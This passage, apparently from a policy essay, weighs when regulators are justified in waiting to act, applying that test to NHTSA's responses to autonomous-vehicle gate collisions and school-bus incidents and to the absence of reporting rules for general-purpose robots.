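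Delay is easier to defend if officials can say what they are waiting to learn and companies must provide that information. It also helps if officials have decided in advance what would end the wait, such as a certain number of school-bus violations in a month. Harm during the wait should be small, and the design should still be cheap to change afterward. Delay is a failure if the same harm keeps recurring while officials learn nothing new, or if they already know enough to act and do not.

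By these standards, NHTSA's handling of the gate collisions was defensible. Nobody was hurt, the fleet was small, and the agency kept receiving crash reports while it investigated. Its record on school buses is worse. The incidents of January 2026 were an early sign that the fix had not worked, but NHTSA opened its formal inquiry into the fix ten months later. It may have been collecting evidence throughout, but it could have demanded a count of every encounter with a stopped bus as a condition of accepting the fix.

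The case for waiting is weakest for general-purpose robots in warehouses and homes. Few are in use, so regulators still have time to learn about them before they become hard to change. But no American, European or Chinese rule that Liu reviewed requires companies to report regularly on where these robots work and what they do there. Without such reports, regulators would learn very little by waiting another year.
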